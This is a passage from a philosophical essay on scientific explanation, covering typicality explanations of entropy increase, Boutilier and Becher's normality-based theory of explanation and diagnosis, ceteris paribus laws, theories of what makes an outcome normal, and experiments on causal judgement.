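The explanation starts with all the gas in one half of the box, which is an extremely atypical condition. In a laboratory, someone put the gas there. But that person also depends on low-entropy conditions, which Goldstein traces back to the sun. The earth absorbs sunlight as high-energy photons and gives off the energy as many more low-energy photons, whose total entropy is much larger. This allows entropy to fall in some places on earth. The chain continues back to an early universe with very low entropy. Roger Penrose estimated that initial states like that of our universe fill only about one part in 10<sup>10<sup>123</sup></sup> of the phase space. If only typical things have explanations, the universe's initial state has no explanation.

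Defenders can reply that typicality explains what happened after the beginning, not the beginning itself. Almost all the microstates compatible with a low-entropy start lead to rising entropy, and that may be enough to explain the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer likewise doesn't cover why anyone put it in hot water.

However, the premise about the gas's initial state is harder to leave out than the person with the thermometer. Because the laws of motion are reversible, the same count of microstates applies to the past. Almost all microstates of a gas that is now half spread out came from a more even state, so typicality supports the false conclusion that the gas was recently more spread out than it is now. To exclude this conclusion, we have to add that the gas started with low entropy.

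Boltzmann once suggested that our surroundings began as a chance fluctuation in a universe in equilibrium. Richard Feynman called this "ridiculous". Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so we should expect a fluctuation no larger than we need to account for what we see now. We would then have no reason to expect newly discovered bones to resemble the ones we already have, or new history books to agree about Napoleon. Since such expectations turn out to be right, Feynman concluded that we must add to the laws of physics the hypothesis that the universe used to be more ordered.

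Goldstein hopes for something less arbitrary. Because gravity pulls matter into clumps, clumped states have higher entropy than evenly spread ones. The simplest starting point for the universe, with matter spread uniformly through space, therefore has very low entropy, as the explanation requires. Goldstein calls such a start natural and even typical. But it can't be typical by his own criterion, because by Penrose's figure it occupies a tiny region of phase space. He relies on a judgement about which beginnings are simple and uncontrived, and he accepts that a hypothesis about the beginning would in effect be an additional physical law.

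### From almost all gases to this one

Frigg and Werndl ask how facts about what systems typically do can explain what one system did. Exceptional gases also satisfy the premises of the typicality explanation. If a gas started on the left in one of the rare microstates that keep it there, gases in its macrostate would still typically spread.

Goldstein sees no problem here as a scientist, and asks what more we could reasonably expect from an explanation. He adds that science always involves uncertainty, since nobody can strictly prove any theory, including mechanics. But this confuses uncertainty about whether a theory is true with uncertainty about what would happen if it were. Doubts about the laws of mechanics don't affect whether those laws, if true, would guarantee an outcome. The typicality explanation doesn't guarantee the outcome even if all its premises are certain.

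Under the Typical Principle, a fact about what gases typically do can justify a belief about a particular gas, but only in light of all the evidence. In Wilhelm's example, a scientist called Amber knows that gases typically reach equilibrium, so she should believe that the gas in front of her will. Then a colleague tells her that he has carefully prepared this gas so that it won't. Gases still typically reach equilibrium, but doing so is no longer typical among the possibilities that her evidence allows, so she should stop believing that this gas will.

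That solves the problem for belief, but explanations are harder to tie to evidence. Railton complained that Hempel made statistical explanations depend on what people know, and a typicality explanation that used Amber's evidence would have the same defect. If we instead use facts about the gas, whether or not anyone knows them, we have to decide which facts to include. If we include its exact microstate, the set of possibilities has only one member, and whatever the gas does is trivially typical. For gases, it is sensible to include only the macrostate, because it describes everything about the initial arrangement that an ordinary observer could detect, but the definition of typicality doesn't require this choice.

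Where an explanation can stop also depends on the question. If someone asks why Amber's gas stayed on the left while another gas spread, the answer lies in their microstates and what her colleague did. The two gases differ, unlike Railton's uranium atoms, but an explanation that cites only their shared macrostate omits this difference.

One of Badino's examples suggests when a typicality fact can help explain a single case. Professional pianists typically have agile hands. This may mean only that the great majority of them do, which by itself is a statistical correlation. It may also mean that a pianist's training tends to produce agile hands. If we ask why a particular pianist has agile hands, "because nearly all pianists do" is a poor answer, while "because of her training" is a good one, since she went through the training herself.

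The gas is more like the second answer. It contains an enormous number of freely moving particles, which is part of why spreading is typical for gases and also part of what happened in this box. The short tail of one bobcat is more like the first. The fact that bobcats typically have short tails is a good reason to expect one on the next bobcat we meet, and it may satisfy someone who thought the animal had been injured. But we don't learn from it what made this bobcat's tail short, which presumably has to do with its genes and how it grew.

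## Explanation by what normally follows

People who say that the grass is wet because the sprinkler was on rely on the loose idea that a running sprinkler normally wets the grass. They have rarely worked out a probability or measured a set of exceptions. Boutilier and Becher base a theory of explanation on this idea of what normally happens, and the theory requires only a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal.

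### Normality orderings and default conditionals

A normality ordering is a transitive relation between possible situations, so if *u* is at least as normal as *v*, and *v* is at least as normal as *w*, then *u* is at least as normal as *w*. In the simplest orderings, any two situations are comparable, so every situation has a rank.

In one such ordering for a lawn, rain and a running sprinkler each move a situation down one rank. A cover on the lawn is more unusual, so it moves the situation down two.

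| Rank | Situations |
|---|---|
| 0 (most normal) | No rain, sprinkler off, no cover, dry grass |
| 1 | Rain only, wet grass; sprinkler only, wet grass |
| 2 | Rain and sprinkler, wet grass; cover only, dry grass |
| 3 | Rain and cover, dry grass; sprinkler and cover, dry grass |
| 4 | Rain, sprinkler and cover, dry grass |
| 5 | The eight remaining situations, such as rain, no cover and dry grass |

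The default conditional A ⇒ B, "if A, then normally B", is true when B holds in all the most normal situations where A holds. The most normal situation with rain is at rank 1, and the grass is wet there, so rain ⇒ wet grass. The most normal situation with both rain and a cover is at rank 3, and the grass is dry there, so rain and cover ⇒ dry grass. Both conditionals are true in the same ordering. If "rain ⇒ wet grass" meant that rain always wets the grass, both could be true only if rain and a cover never occurred together.

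The same kind of ordering can rank situations by how plausible a person finds them. She believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. When she learns A, she comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible situations where A holds. On this reading, A ⇒ B means that she would believe B if she came to believe A. Boutilier and Becher use the plausibility reading for their general theory and the normality reading for default rules and fault diagnosis.

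### The three conditions on a predictive explanation

Write ¬β for "β is false". For Boutilier and Becher, α is a predictive explanation of β for a person if:

- α and β have the same standing in her beliefs: she believes both, disbelieves both or is undecided about both;
- α ⇒ β;
- ¬β ⇒ ¬α.

Suppose the table gives Anna's view of her lawn before she looks outside. She believes that it didn't rain and that the grass is dry. Rain explains wet grass for her because she disbelieves both rain and wet grass, rain ⇒ wet grass holds, and there was no rain in the most plausible situation with dry grass. Rain together with a cover over the lawn does not explain wet grass, because it leads her to expect dry grass.

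The demand for equal standing excludes explanations that conflict with what Anna already thinks. Suppose she believed that the grass was dry but had no idea whether the sprinkler was on. The sprinkler could not explain wet grass for her, because she would already allow that it might be running and still expect dry grass. It would also be odd for her to explain wet grass by rain if she were unsure whether the grass was wet but sure that it hadn't rained.

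The condition ¬β ⇒ ¬α is needed for facts that a person already believes. Suppose Anna now believes that it rained, that the sprinkler was off and that the grass is wet. Every belief of hers then passes the test α ⇒ β, even the belief that grass is green, because accepting something she already believes changes nothing and leaves her believing that the grass is wet. So she has to suspend her belief that the grass is wet. Boutilier and Becher describe this as adding, to the situations she thinks possible, the most plausible ones in which the grass is dry. Suppose there is one of these, with no rain and the sprinkler off. She now has two situations in mind:

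- rain, sprinkler off, wet grass;
- no rain, sprinkler off, dry grass.

If she accepts that it rained, only the situation with wet grass is left, and she again believes that the grass is wet. If she accepts that the sprinkler was off, both situations are left, so she doesn't regain that belief. So the rain explains the wet grass and the sprinkler's being off does not. Boutilier and Becher prove that, for two things she believes, this test gives the same answer as ¬β ⇒ ¬α.

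Jones took vitamin C before his cold cleared up. For anyone who thinks that vitamin C makes no difference to colds, this condition also rules it out as an explanation of his recovery. He would presumably have taken it even if his cold had lasted, so ¬β ⇒ ¬α is false. A theory that required only that the outcome normally follow would count the vitamin C as an explanation.

### Why "no cover" can go unsaid

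In the table, "it rained and there was no cover" explains the wet grass just as well as "it rained". The most normal situation with rain has no cover, so it is also the most normal situation with rain and no cover. In general, adding or dropping a premise that normally holds anyway doesn't stop the explanation from working. Logicians call the rule for adding such premises cautious monotony and the rule for dropping them cautious transitivity. Both rules hold in the logic of explanation that Molick and Belle (2026) build on a plausibility ordering in *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing*.

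A deductivist may answer that "no cover" is still a premise, only an unspoken one. Boutilier and Becher partly agree. Once Anna accepts that it rained, she will believe that there was no cover, and they call this a tacit assumption, which a speaker can state if someone questions the explanation. But Anna infers it from the rain and her ordering, without checking for a tarpaulin, and she sets aside every other abnormal condition in the same step. This answers the objection that no one could list all the exceptions.

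Lawns are normally wet after rain, but this doesn't guarantee that the lawn was wet this morning, since a tarpaulin may have covered it. To turn the explanation into a deduction, we would have to add that this was one of the most normal mornings on which it rained. That premise isn't trivial, but nobody could know it without knowing that none of the exceptions occurred.

An exploding tanker full of milk would wet the lawn, so it meets the conditions too. Boutilier and Becher therefore rank explanations by how plausible they are in themselves. In Anna's ordering, the most plausible situations with wet grass have either rain or a running sprinkler but not both. Rain is therefore a preferred explanation, and so is the sprinkler. The combination of the two also explains the wet grass but is not preferred.

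### Weak and "might" explanations

Some explanations allow for an outcome without predicting it. Fred can shop at a supermarket close to home or at either of two more distant ones, East and West. We expect him at the nearest, but see him at East. Someone explains that he dislikes the service at the nearest one. This leads us to expect him at East or West, but not at East in particular.

Boutilier and Becher call this a "might" explanation. It requires only that α ⇒ ¬β be false, so that someone who accepted α would no longer rule out β. (If she already believes β, she must also believe α.) A might explanation doesn't predict the outcome, and the same fact can be a might explanation of an outcome and of its opposite. In this sense, Fred's dislike of the service explains why he went to East, and it would also have explained why he didn't go.

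A weak explanation is stronger than a might explanation but weaker than a predictive one. It differs from a predictive explanation only in orderings where some situations are not comparable. In such orderings, the most normal situations in which α holds may form several groups that cannot be compared for normality, and α weakly explains β if β holds throughout at least one group. If Fred's trips to East and to West are equally normal, they form a single group, and his dislike of the service is only a might explanation of his going to East. If the trips are not comparable, they form two groups, and his dislike of the service weakly explains his going to East.

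David Poole's Theorist, an early system for automated explanation, finds weak explanations. Suppose its rules are that students are adults, that adults have jobs and that students don't have jobs. One situation is more normal than another if it breaks only some of the rules that the other breaks. An adult student with a job breaks only the rule that students don't have jobs, and an adult student without a job breaks only the rule that adults have jobs. Neither situation is more normal, so being a student weakly explains both having a job and not having one.

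The conflict disappears if specific rules take priority over general ones, because the rule about students then outweighs the rule about adults, and being a student predicts having no job. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) describes an ordering that gives specific rules this priority.

### A lamp with two parts

The difference between predicting and permitting matters in practice in model-based diagnosis. A diagnostic program starts from a description of how a device should work. When the device does something unexpected, the program searches for faulty parts that would account for it.

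Boutilier and Becher's example is a lamp in which the bulb and the plug can fail. The light can be bright, dim or dark. The only rule in the description is that the light is bright if the bulb and the plug both work. Parts normally work, so we expect a bright light, but we see a dim one.

Consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter and others developed, looks for faults that are logically consistent with the description and the reading. A faulty bulb, a faulty plug, or both together are consistent with a dim light, but Reiter preferred diagnoses with no unnecessary faults. A faulty bulb is also consistent with a dark light or a bright one, because the description contains no rule about what a lamp with a faulty bulb does. Boutilier and Becher show that such diagnoses, which merely permit the reading, are "might" explanations, and they call them "excuses".

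Abductive diagnosis requires the fault to predict the reading, so the program needs rules about faulty behaviour. Suppose we add that the light is dim if exactly one part is faulty and dark if both are. One situation is more normal than another if its faulty parts are a proper subset of the other's. In the most normal situations with a faulty bulb, the plug works, so "the bulb is faulty" now predicts the dim light. "The bulb and the plug are faulty" predicts a dark one, much as rain with a cover over the grass predicts dry grass.

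Whether a diagnosis predicts a reading also depends on how finely we describe the reading. If we know only that any fault makes the light dim or dark, we can predict from a faulty bulb that the light is not bright, but not that it is dim. Our knowledge is often this limited. An engineer may know that a weak battery makes a digital display show strange readings without knowing which ones. If we required prediction in such cases, the program would have no diagnosis at all. That is a good practical reason to accept excuses, but a weaker reason to call them full explanations. Hempel would presumably have called the account of Fred's shopping partial, as he did Freud's account of the wrong date.

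The lamp example favours deductivists because the lamp has only two parts. We can easily say "the bulb is faulty and the plug works", which, together with the rules about faults, entails that the light is dim. Assuming by default that the plug works saves only a few words. Default assumptions are much more useful in the lawn example, where we could not list every possible exception.

### Dependence on a person's beliefs

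Railton complained that Hempel's statistical explanations depend on what people know. Boutilier and Becher's depend on what a person believes, even if the belief is false. On their account, someone who thinks a rain dance normally brings rain can explain last night's rain by last night's dance.

They defend some of this dependence. Suppose that it rains most nights and that a cover usually keeps the lawn dry. If the grass is wet one morning, a natural explanation is that someone took the cover off, and the rain is a background condition. On a lawn where covers are rare, we would cite the rain, although the physics is the same. This is a good reason to let expectations decide which of the causes to mention, but it doesn't help with the rain dance, which isn't one of them. To exclude the dance, we could require that α be true and that the ordering reflect what is in fact normal, but then something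 other than the person's beliefs has to determine the ordering.

The demand for equal standing causes a separate problem. Someone who sees wet grass and wonders whether it rained believes the grass is wet but is undecided about the rain, so under this demand the rain can't explain the wet grass for her. Williams and Foo, in *Determining Explanations using Transmutations*, point out that explaining a belief by something not yet believed is the usual aim of this kind of reasoning. Boutilier and Becher reply that people don't fully accept an observation until they have also accepted an explanation of it. That seems a strained description of someone looking at wet grass, but their test would give the right answer if we applied it to her beliefs before she looked outside.

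Williams and Foo also object that the theory can't rank two explanations that a person already accepts, since all her beliefs are equally plausible to her. They give each belief a number for how firmly she holds it. Following the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, they count α as a reason for β if raising α's number, while changing the other numbers as little as possible, would raise β's. The best explanation of β is the one that can raise β's number most. Boutilier and Becher see nothing left to rank at this stage, because a person who accepts an observation also accepts its most plausible explanations.

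### The barometer and the storm

When a barometer falls sharply, a storm normally follows. Someone who expected steady pressure and fine weather disbelieves that the barometer will fall and that a storm will come. She would expect a storm if she learned of the fall, and she associates fine weather with a steady barometer. The falling barometer therefore meets all three conditions and counts as explaining the storm. Wet grass counts as explaining rain in the same way.

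Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, raise the barometer case against Gärdenfors and distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Suppose a doctor tells Bob that David has a disease. Bob won't accept a symptom as the answer if he asks why David has the disease, but it is a good answer if he asks why the doctor thinks so. In the same way, a forecaster's belief that the barometer has fallen can explain her belief that a storm is coming, and vice versa.

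On this view, Boutilier and Becher's theory works best as an account of what explains beliefs. Boutilier and Becher could accept this, since they call their explanations "epistemic", meaning that the explanations concern what a person knows or believes. But people who ask why there was a storm are not asking why anyone believed there was one. Chajewska and Halpern require an explanation of a fact to cite things that come before that fact in a causal structure, along with the relevant part of the structure if the listener doesn't know it.

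Boutilier and Becher suggest finding the causal direction by intervening. If we could wet the grass by some independent means, this wouldn't make it rain. *Causes and Explanations* gives the same kind of reason for denying that the barometer explains the rain: forcing the barometer to rise would not stop the rain.

Boutilier and Becher's conditions leave out direction, and they also fail to distinguish an actual cause from a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the bottle had not shattered, neither of them would have thrown. So for someone who knows all this, Billy's throw meets the conditions just as Suzy's does, though his rock never hit the intact bottle.

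Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use the example to introduce a definition of causation that distinguishes between the two throws. Roughly, A caused B if there is some true fact C such that, if A had not happened and C had still been true, B would not have happened. Here, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If we keep this fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar fact makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle and so we can't keep fixed that it missed.

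Their definition requires that, in any state the person considers possible where both α and β hold, at least part of α belongs to a cause of β. It also requires that α would bring about β in every state she considers possible, and that no weaker statement would do. Suppose Anna isn't sure whether there was a cover over the grass. Then "it rained" doesn't explain the wet grass for her, because in one of the states she considers possible the rain would have left the grass dry. She needs "it rained and there was no cover". If the thought of a cover never occurs to her, "it rained" is enough.

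Adding causation in this way brings back a guarantee, though only across the states that a person considers possible. Halpern and Pass use normality for another purpose, to limit which alternatives matter when we look for causes. Suppose Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have disarmed by entering a secret 100-digit code. On the standard definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, running away caused the explosion, because the bomb would not have gone off if he had entered the right code. But if Bob doesn't know the code, entering it would be highly abnormal, so we can disregard that alternative.

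### Recent logics that keep or drop entailment

A theory of explanation can require causal direction without requiring entailment, and vice versa. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, require both. In their example, a sensor turns on a sprinkler beside a road in sunny weather, cloud brings rain, rain or the sprinkler wets the road, and a wet road is slippery. We can deduce that the road is wet because we know it is slippery, but the causal rules run only from wet to slippery, so we learn that the road is wet but not why. This is Aristotle's distinction between the two arguments about the planets. They also keep his link between explanation and necessity, so an effect must follow whenever its cause is present. In the example, the road must be wet whenever it rains, which would be false if a tarpaulin covered the road.

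Molick and Belle drop entailment but add no causal condition. In the first version of their logic, a hypothesis explains an observation if, together with background knowledge, it entails the observation. Flu, for example, explains a cough and a fever if the doctor knows that flu always brings both. They then replace "always" with a conditional that has to hold only in the most plausible states. The doctor can now explain the symptoms by flu without assuming that every case of flu brings a fever.

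Eliano (2026), in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, treats deduction as necessary but not sufficient for explanation. The hypothesis and the background theory must be consistent and must together entail the observation, and neither may entail it alone. This last requirement stops "the grass is wet" from explaining itself. Eliano supports the deductive requirement mainly by appealing to Aristotle and to Hempel and Oppenheim, and acknowledges that other philosophers reject it. These logics show that both positions can be made precise, but they add little to the case for either, since each starts from a definition of explanation that either requires entailment or doesn't.

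### What the ordering takes for granted

Another objection is that the theory counts anything the ordering already links as explained. For instance, if bobcats normally have short tails, "it's a bobcat" explains an animal's short tail. This explanation depends entirely on the default conditional, and the theory doesn't explain why that conditional is true. Boutilier and Becher acknowledge that they take such background knowledge for granted. They add that scientists often want to explain a correlation itself by finding a causal law, and that this would require a way to revise the conditionals as well as the beliefs.

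A defender can say that every explanation has to take something for granted. Hempel's deductions also use laws without explaining them, and we can explain separately why bobcats have short tails. But Hempel required the law to be true. If the ordering only records what someone expects, she may learn from the explanation only that the outcome was the sort of thing she expects.

The logic has other odd results. Every statement normally follows from itself, so "the grass is wet" is always a predictive explanation of the wet grass. "The sprinkler was on and Fred's office door was open" is also one, if the door has no bearing on the lawn. "It rained or there was a cover" is another, because rain is more normal than a cover in Anna's ordering, so it rained in the most normal situation where either holds.

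Boutilier and Becher leave such cases to pragmatics, the study of what is useful to say in a conversation. This is plausible for "it rained or there was a cover", which would mislead someone who wants to know about the rain. It is less plausible for the office door, which seems irrelevant to why the grass is wet, whoever is asking. Halpern and Pass exclude the door by requiring that no weaker statement would be enough.

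The theory also shares Hempel's difficulty with improbable outcomes. People with untreated syphilis normally don't develop paresis, so syphilis is not even a "might" explanation of a patient's paresis. Boutilier and Becher discuss a similar case, in which unsafe sex seems to explain why someone has AIDS although it would not have led us to expect it. They suggest that another kind of explanation might only have to make the outcome more plausible, just as Gärdenfors proposed that an explanation should make the outcome more probable.

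## What makes an outcome normal

Boutilier and Becher's theory leaves open where its ordering of situations comes from. Much of the ordering would have to come from generalisations such as "rain wets the grass", which people accept even though they know of exceptions.

### Generalisations that survive their exceptions

In a 1959 essay on historical explanation, Scriven held that historians rely on truisms about what people normally do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives a suitable example: people who want something and believe that a certain act is the best way to get it will try to do that act. This helps explain why a general who wanted to take a town, and thought a night attack was his best chance, attacked at night. People sometimes fail to do what they think best, out of fear or forgetfulness, but nobody drops the truism because of these exceptions.

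Scriven called such statements "normic". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz writes them as default conditionals of the form "if A, then normally B". He hopes they can save Hempel's model from the objection that history has no strict laws. Schumann (2019), in *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel's Model of Historical Explanation?*, replies that Schurz misreads Dray as a supporter of such laws. Either way, defending the model with normic laws means giving up entailment, because the truism and the general's aims don't guarantee that he attacked.

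Hempel came to see that physics has a similar problem. In his 1988 essay "Provisos", he pointed out that we can derive the orbits of two stars from Newton's theory of gravitation only on the proviso that no other forces, such as magnetic ones, affect them. We can't determine from the theory whether that is so. Canfield and Lehrer had made much the same point in 1961, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A thread breaks if it carries more weight than it can bear, unless a magnet holds the weight up. We can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but we would also have to rule out everything else that might save the thread.

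Philosophers call a law with an open-ended hedge of this kind a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts (1999) discuss the law of demand, according to which the price of a good rises when demand rises and supply stays constant, unless something interferes. They see little hope of giving a finite list of everything that would count as interference. And if "interference" means whatever keeps the price from rising, the law is trivial, like the catch-all law about the inkwell. They conclude that such statements are not laws.

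Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that we treat the hedge as a promise. Someone who asserts the law about threads promises that whenever an overloaded thread holds, some factor that wasn't made up for the occasion will explain why. A magnet qualifies because it also attracts any nails lying nearby. The speaker doesn't have to list the exceptions in advance.

Schurz objects that this promise is too easy to keep, even for an absurd law such as "other things being equal, the lawn gets wet when the neighbour sneezes". When the neighbour sneezes and the lawn stays dry, the dryness has an independent explanation, namely that no rain fell and nobody ran the sprinkler, so the law still counts as acceptable. Schurz proved more generally that if an outcome has deterministic causes that we can identify independently, then almost any unrelated condition forms an acceptable ceteris paribus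 law with it.

He also showed that the proposal presupposes determinism. When Mackie's unreliable machine takes a shilling and gives nothing, no factor explains the failure. The proposal therefore rejects "A shilling gets you a candy bar, other things being equal", yet it accepts the law about sneezing. Pietroski and Rey could add that A must help to bring about B whenever the law holds, which would exclude the law about sneezing. But then we would need to know what brings about what before we could tell which hedged laws are acceptable.

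Another approach is to read "other things being equal" as "normally". This only helps if we can say what "normally" means.

### Frequency, function and selection

The simplest answer is that an outcome is normal if it happens in most cases. *Statistical and Non-Statistical Normality* (2013) defends a similar claim, that "normal", used as a description, has to imply a majority. This seems right for rain and grass, and it would make the ordering independent of anyone's beliefs.

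It works less well for living things. Andrew Lavin, in *The Explanatory Link Account of Normality*, points out that a walnut normally grows into a walnut tree, although most walnuts never do. He adds that four legs would still be normal for dogs if most had lost one to amputation. Lavin accepts that "normal" also has a statistical sense, in which three legs would be normal, so the example doesn't show which sense matters for explanation. In that world, learning that an animal was a dog would not lead us to expect four legs, and on Boutilier and Becher's theory it would not explain them either. Yet "because it's a dog" still seems a fair answer to why the few dogs with four legs have them.

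Frequencies also depend on the group we count. A resting pulse of 45 is common among trained cyclists and rare among adults in general. Christopher Boorse based an account of health on statistical normality. According to Lavin's *Normality Judgments* (2019), Elselijn Kingma objected that nobody can choose the right comparison groups without already relying on a notion of what is normal.

A second source of normality is a thing's purpose. Sprinklers are for wetting grass and hearts are for pumping blood. A heart that stops pumping has failed to do what it is for, no matter how many other hearts have stopped. For organisms, the purpose can come from natural selection. On Ruth Millikan's account, as Lavin reconstructs it, a feature is normal if selection established it in the history of a line of reproducing things.

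Schurz argues in *What is 'Normal'?* (2001) that evolution links function to frequency, so what is prototypical for an evolved system should also be common. He is replying to other philosophers, who had held that normic laws describe a prototype regardless of what the majority does. His reason is that organisms survive by keeping themselves in certain states despite disturbances, and a lineage that usually failed at this would have died out. *Non-Monotonic Reasoning from an Evolution-Theoretic Perspective* (2005) adds that human reasoning should therefore be well suited to normic laws, and reports an experiment in which people's intuitive inferences agreed with the basic patterns of a standard default logic.

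Walnuts are a difficult case for Schurz, because a tree can leave descendants even if nearly all its nuts rot. He could restrict the law to walnuts that land in suitable soil and are not eaten by squirrels. But "suitable" may only mean "such that walnuts normally grow there", in which case the law still depends on "normally".

The more serious limit is that evolution covers only part of what we explain. Schurz extends it to culture and technology, including sprinklers, and he distinguishes normic laws from the ceteris paribus laws of physics. But rain was not selected for wetting lawns. On this view, only the sprinkler's effect is normal in the sense that rests on function, even though "the sprinkler was on" and "it rained" look like the same sort of explanation of wet grass. To say why wet grass is normal after rain, we would have to go back to frequencies or physics.

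### Normality as a matter of explanation

Several philosophers reverse the order and define what is normal by what has, or needs, an explanation. Martin Smith holds that abnormal situations are those that need more explanation. If it rained all night and the grass is wet, nothing further needs explaining. If it rained all night and the grass is dry, there must be some reason, such as a tarpaulin. Smith says that evidence E gives "normic support" to a conclusion P if E would need more explanation with P false than with P true. Rain all night therefore gives normic support to the conclusion that the grass is wet. Normic support differs from high probability, most clearly in lotteries, where a win is improbable but needs no special explanation.

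Bernhard Nickel developed his account to explain what sentences such as "dogs have four legs" mean. Roughly, a feature is characteristic of a kind if explanations of the right sort account for its presence among members of the kind. Only some members need to have the feature at around the time in question. Evolutionary biology explains why there are bullfrogs that croak, so croaking is characteristic of bullfrogs. A normal bullfrog is one that croaks because of the mechanisms in that explanation. Speakers needn't know the explanation, because they defer to biologists, much as they defer to chemists about what counts as gold.

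Lavin tests this on albino ravens. Genetics explains why some ravens are white, but white is not a normal colour for a raven. Nickel answers that the explanation covers only a subgroup, so it supports "albino ravens are white" and not "ravens are white". Lavin replies that many species have several normal colour forms, each of which also comes from a genetic variation in part of the population, so Nickel needs a way to distinguish these forms from albinism. Nickel suggests that albinism harms the bird, and albino feathers are indeed brittle. But Lavin argues that claims about which traits are adaptive for a species tolerate exceptions just as claims about normality do. He sees no other way to make the distinction, because biology has no universal laws to base it on, and frequencies won't work since albinism could become common. If biologists use the notion of normality to decide which variations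 are normal, Nickel's account relies on the notion it is supposed to explain.

This is less conclusive than Lavin suggests. A biologist could compare how many offspring white and black ravens leave in the same surroundings. That comparison is statistical, but it does not depend on how common white ravens are, so it would still count against albinism if most ravens were albino. Lavin could ask which surroundings matter, and "the usual ones" would be a risky answer for Nickel because the same difficulty might arise again, though Lavin has not shown that it must.

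### The circularity charge

A wider circle threatens anyone who wants to use normality to say what explanation is. It needs two claims:

- A explains B only if B holds in the most normal situations in which A holds.
- How normal a situation is depends on whether it has the right sort of explanation, or on how much explanation it needs.

To find out whether rain explains the wet grass, we have to ask whether grass is normally wet after rain, and to find that out, we have to ask whether dry grass after rain would need more explaining than wet grass. Someone who doesn't yet know what explains what can't answer either question. The charge of circularity applies to a philosopher who offers both claims as definitions, but neither claim is circular by itself. Boutilier and Becher make a claim like the first and take the ordering for granted, while Nickel makes a claim like the second to say what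 generic sentences mean.

One way out is to use "explanation" in two senses. We might call a situation normal when ordinary causal processes account for it, and then define everyday explanation by what is normal. This bases the ordering on causal processes. But everyday explanation then depends on causal explanation, and we would have to ask whether causal explanations must entail their outcomes, which is the question we started with.

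Lavin avoids the circle by defining normality in terms of explanation and leaving "explains" undefined. On his account, a feature is normal for a kind if being of that kind explains why an individual has it. It is normal for ravens to be black because a raven is black "because it's a raven". He takes explanations to be answers to why-questions and thinks we understand them better than we understand normality. Having defined normality this way, he can't also define explanation in terms of normality without circularity.

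Some features aren't normal for a kind even though the kind explains them, because the explanation is too indirect. Suppose a runner trips over Lavin as he lies reading in a field. She trips rather than getting wet because he is a human and not a puddle, but it isn't normal for humans to trip runners. Lavin answers that being human matters here only because humans are solid objects, and that a normal feature is one that the kind explains directly.

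His notion of normality is also too broad to supply Boutilier and Becher's ordering. It is normal for a cat to be calico, but also to be black, white or an orange tabby. Knowing that something is a cat does not lead anyone to expect a calico, so the default conditional "if it's a cat, then normally it's calico" is false. Lavin calls such normalities "incomplete", and those that occur unless something interferes "complete". Only the complete ones give default conditionals, and "unless something interferes" is the hedge that Earman and Roberts complained about.

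### "Because it is a dog"

On Lavin's account, being a dog explains why an animal has four legs but doesn't entail that it does, since some dogs have three. Psychologists can test whether people accept explanations of this kind.

Prasada and Dillingham (2006), in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, ran six experiments that compared two sorts of property. People connect having four legs with being a dog as such, but they don't connect being brown with it, even though plenty of dogs are brown. They find "it has four legs because it is a dog" natural and "it is brown because it is a dog" odd. Being common is not enough to make such an explanation acceptable. Most cars have radios, but it sounds odd to say that a car has a radio because it is a car.

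Prasada and Dillingham (2009), in *Representation of Principled Connections*, call the link between dogs and four legs a "principled connection" and argue that it differs from logical, statistical and causal connections. People expect members of the kind to have the property in general, think something is wrong with a member that lacks it, and accept membership of the kind as an explanation for having it. Haward (2021), in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, used invented kinds so that participants could not draw on what they already knew. Participants drew further inferences about the link between blicks and fur from a single sentence such as "It has fur because it is a blick".

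These experiments are good evidence that people accept explanations that don't entail what they explain, but they can't show that people are right to do so. "Because it's a dog" doesn't mention the genes or the embryonic growth that produced the legs, and a deductivist can call it a placeholder for an explanation that mentions them. Lavin holds that it fully answers one sort of question and leaves others open. He has a scar in his left eyebrow because he ran into a table in kindergarten, not because he is human. Someone who asks why an animal has four legs may want to know whether the reason lies in this animal's history, as with the scar, or in the sort of animal it is. "It's a dog" answers that question without implying that every dog has four legs.

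### Why people cite abnormal causes

People often explain outcomes by abnormal causes, although we might expect them to cite normal ones if explanation depends on what is normal. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them too, despite repeated reminders. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

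Participants rated either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem" on a scale from −3 to +3. The statement about the professor averaged 2.2 and the one about the assistant −1.2, although both people were necessary for the problem to occur.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, account for this by ranking causes. For each cause they look for a "witness", an alternative situation that shows the cause made a difference. The professor's witness is the situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, and the assistant's is the one in which only the professor does. There is no problem in either situation. Since assistants may take pens and professors may not, the professor's witness is the more normal of the two, which makes him the better cause.

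A witness must also be at least as normal as what actually happened. A room without oxygen would be very abnormal, so we say that a match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen can count as a cause too.

Halpern and Hitchcock report that a repeat of the pen experiment, by Justin Sytsma and colleagues, found a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professor scored 4.05, barely above the midpoint, and the assistant scored 2.51. When the story allowed professors to take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant's behaviour had not changed, so people seem to judge each cause partly by comparison with the other.

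The ratings fit two views of how norms relate to causation. Mill and Lewis would say that both people caused the problem and that norms affect only which cause we mention. Halpern and Hitchcock think that norms are part of the concept of causing a particular event, and that only the underlying pattern of dependence is objective.

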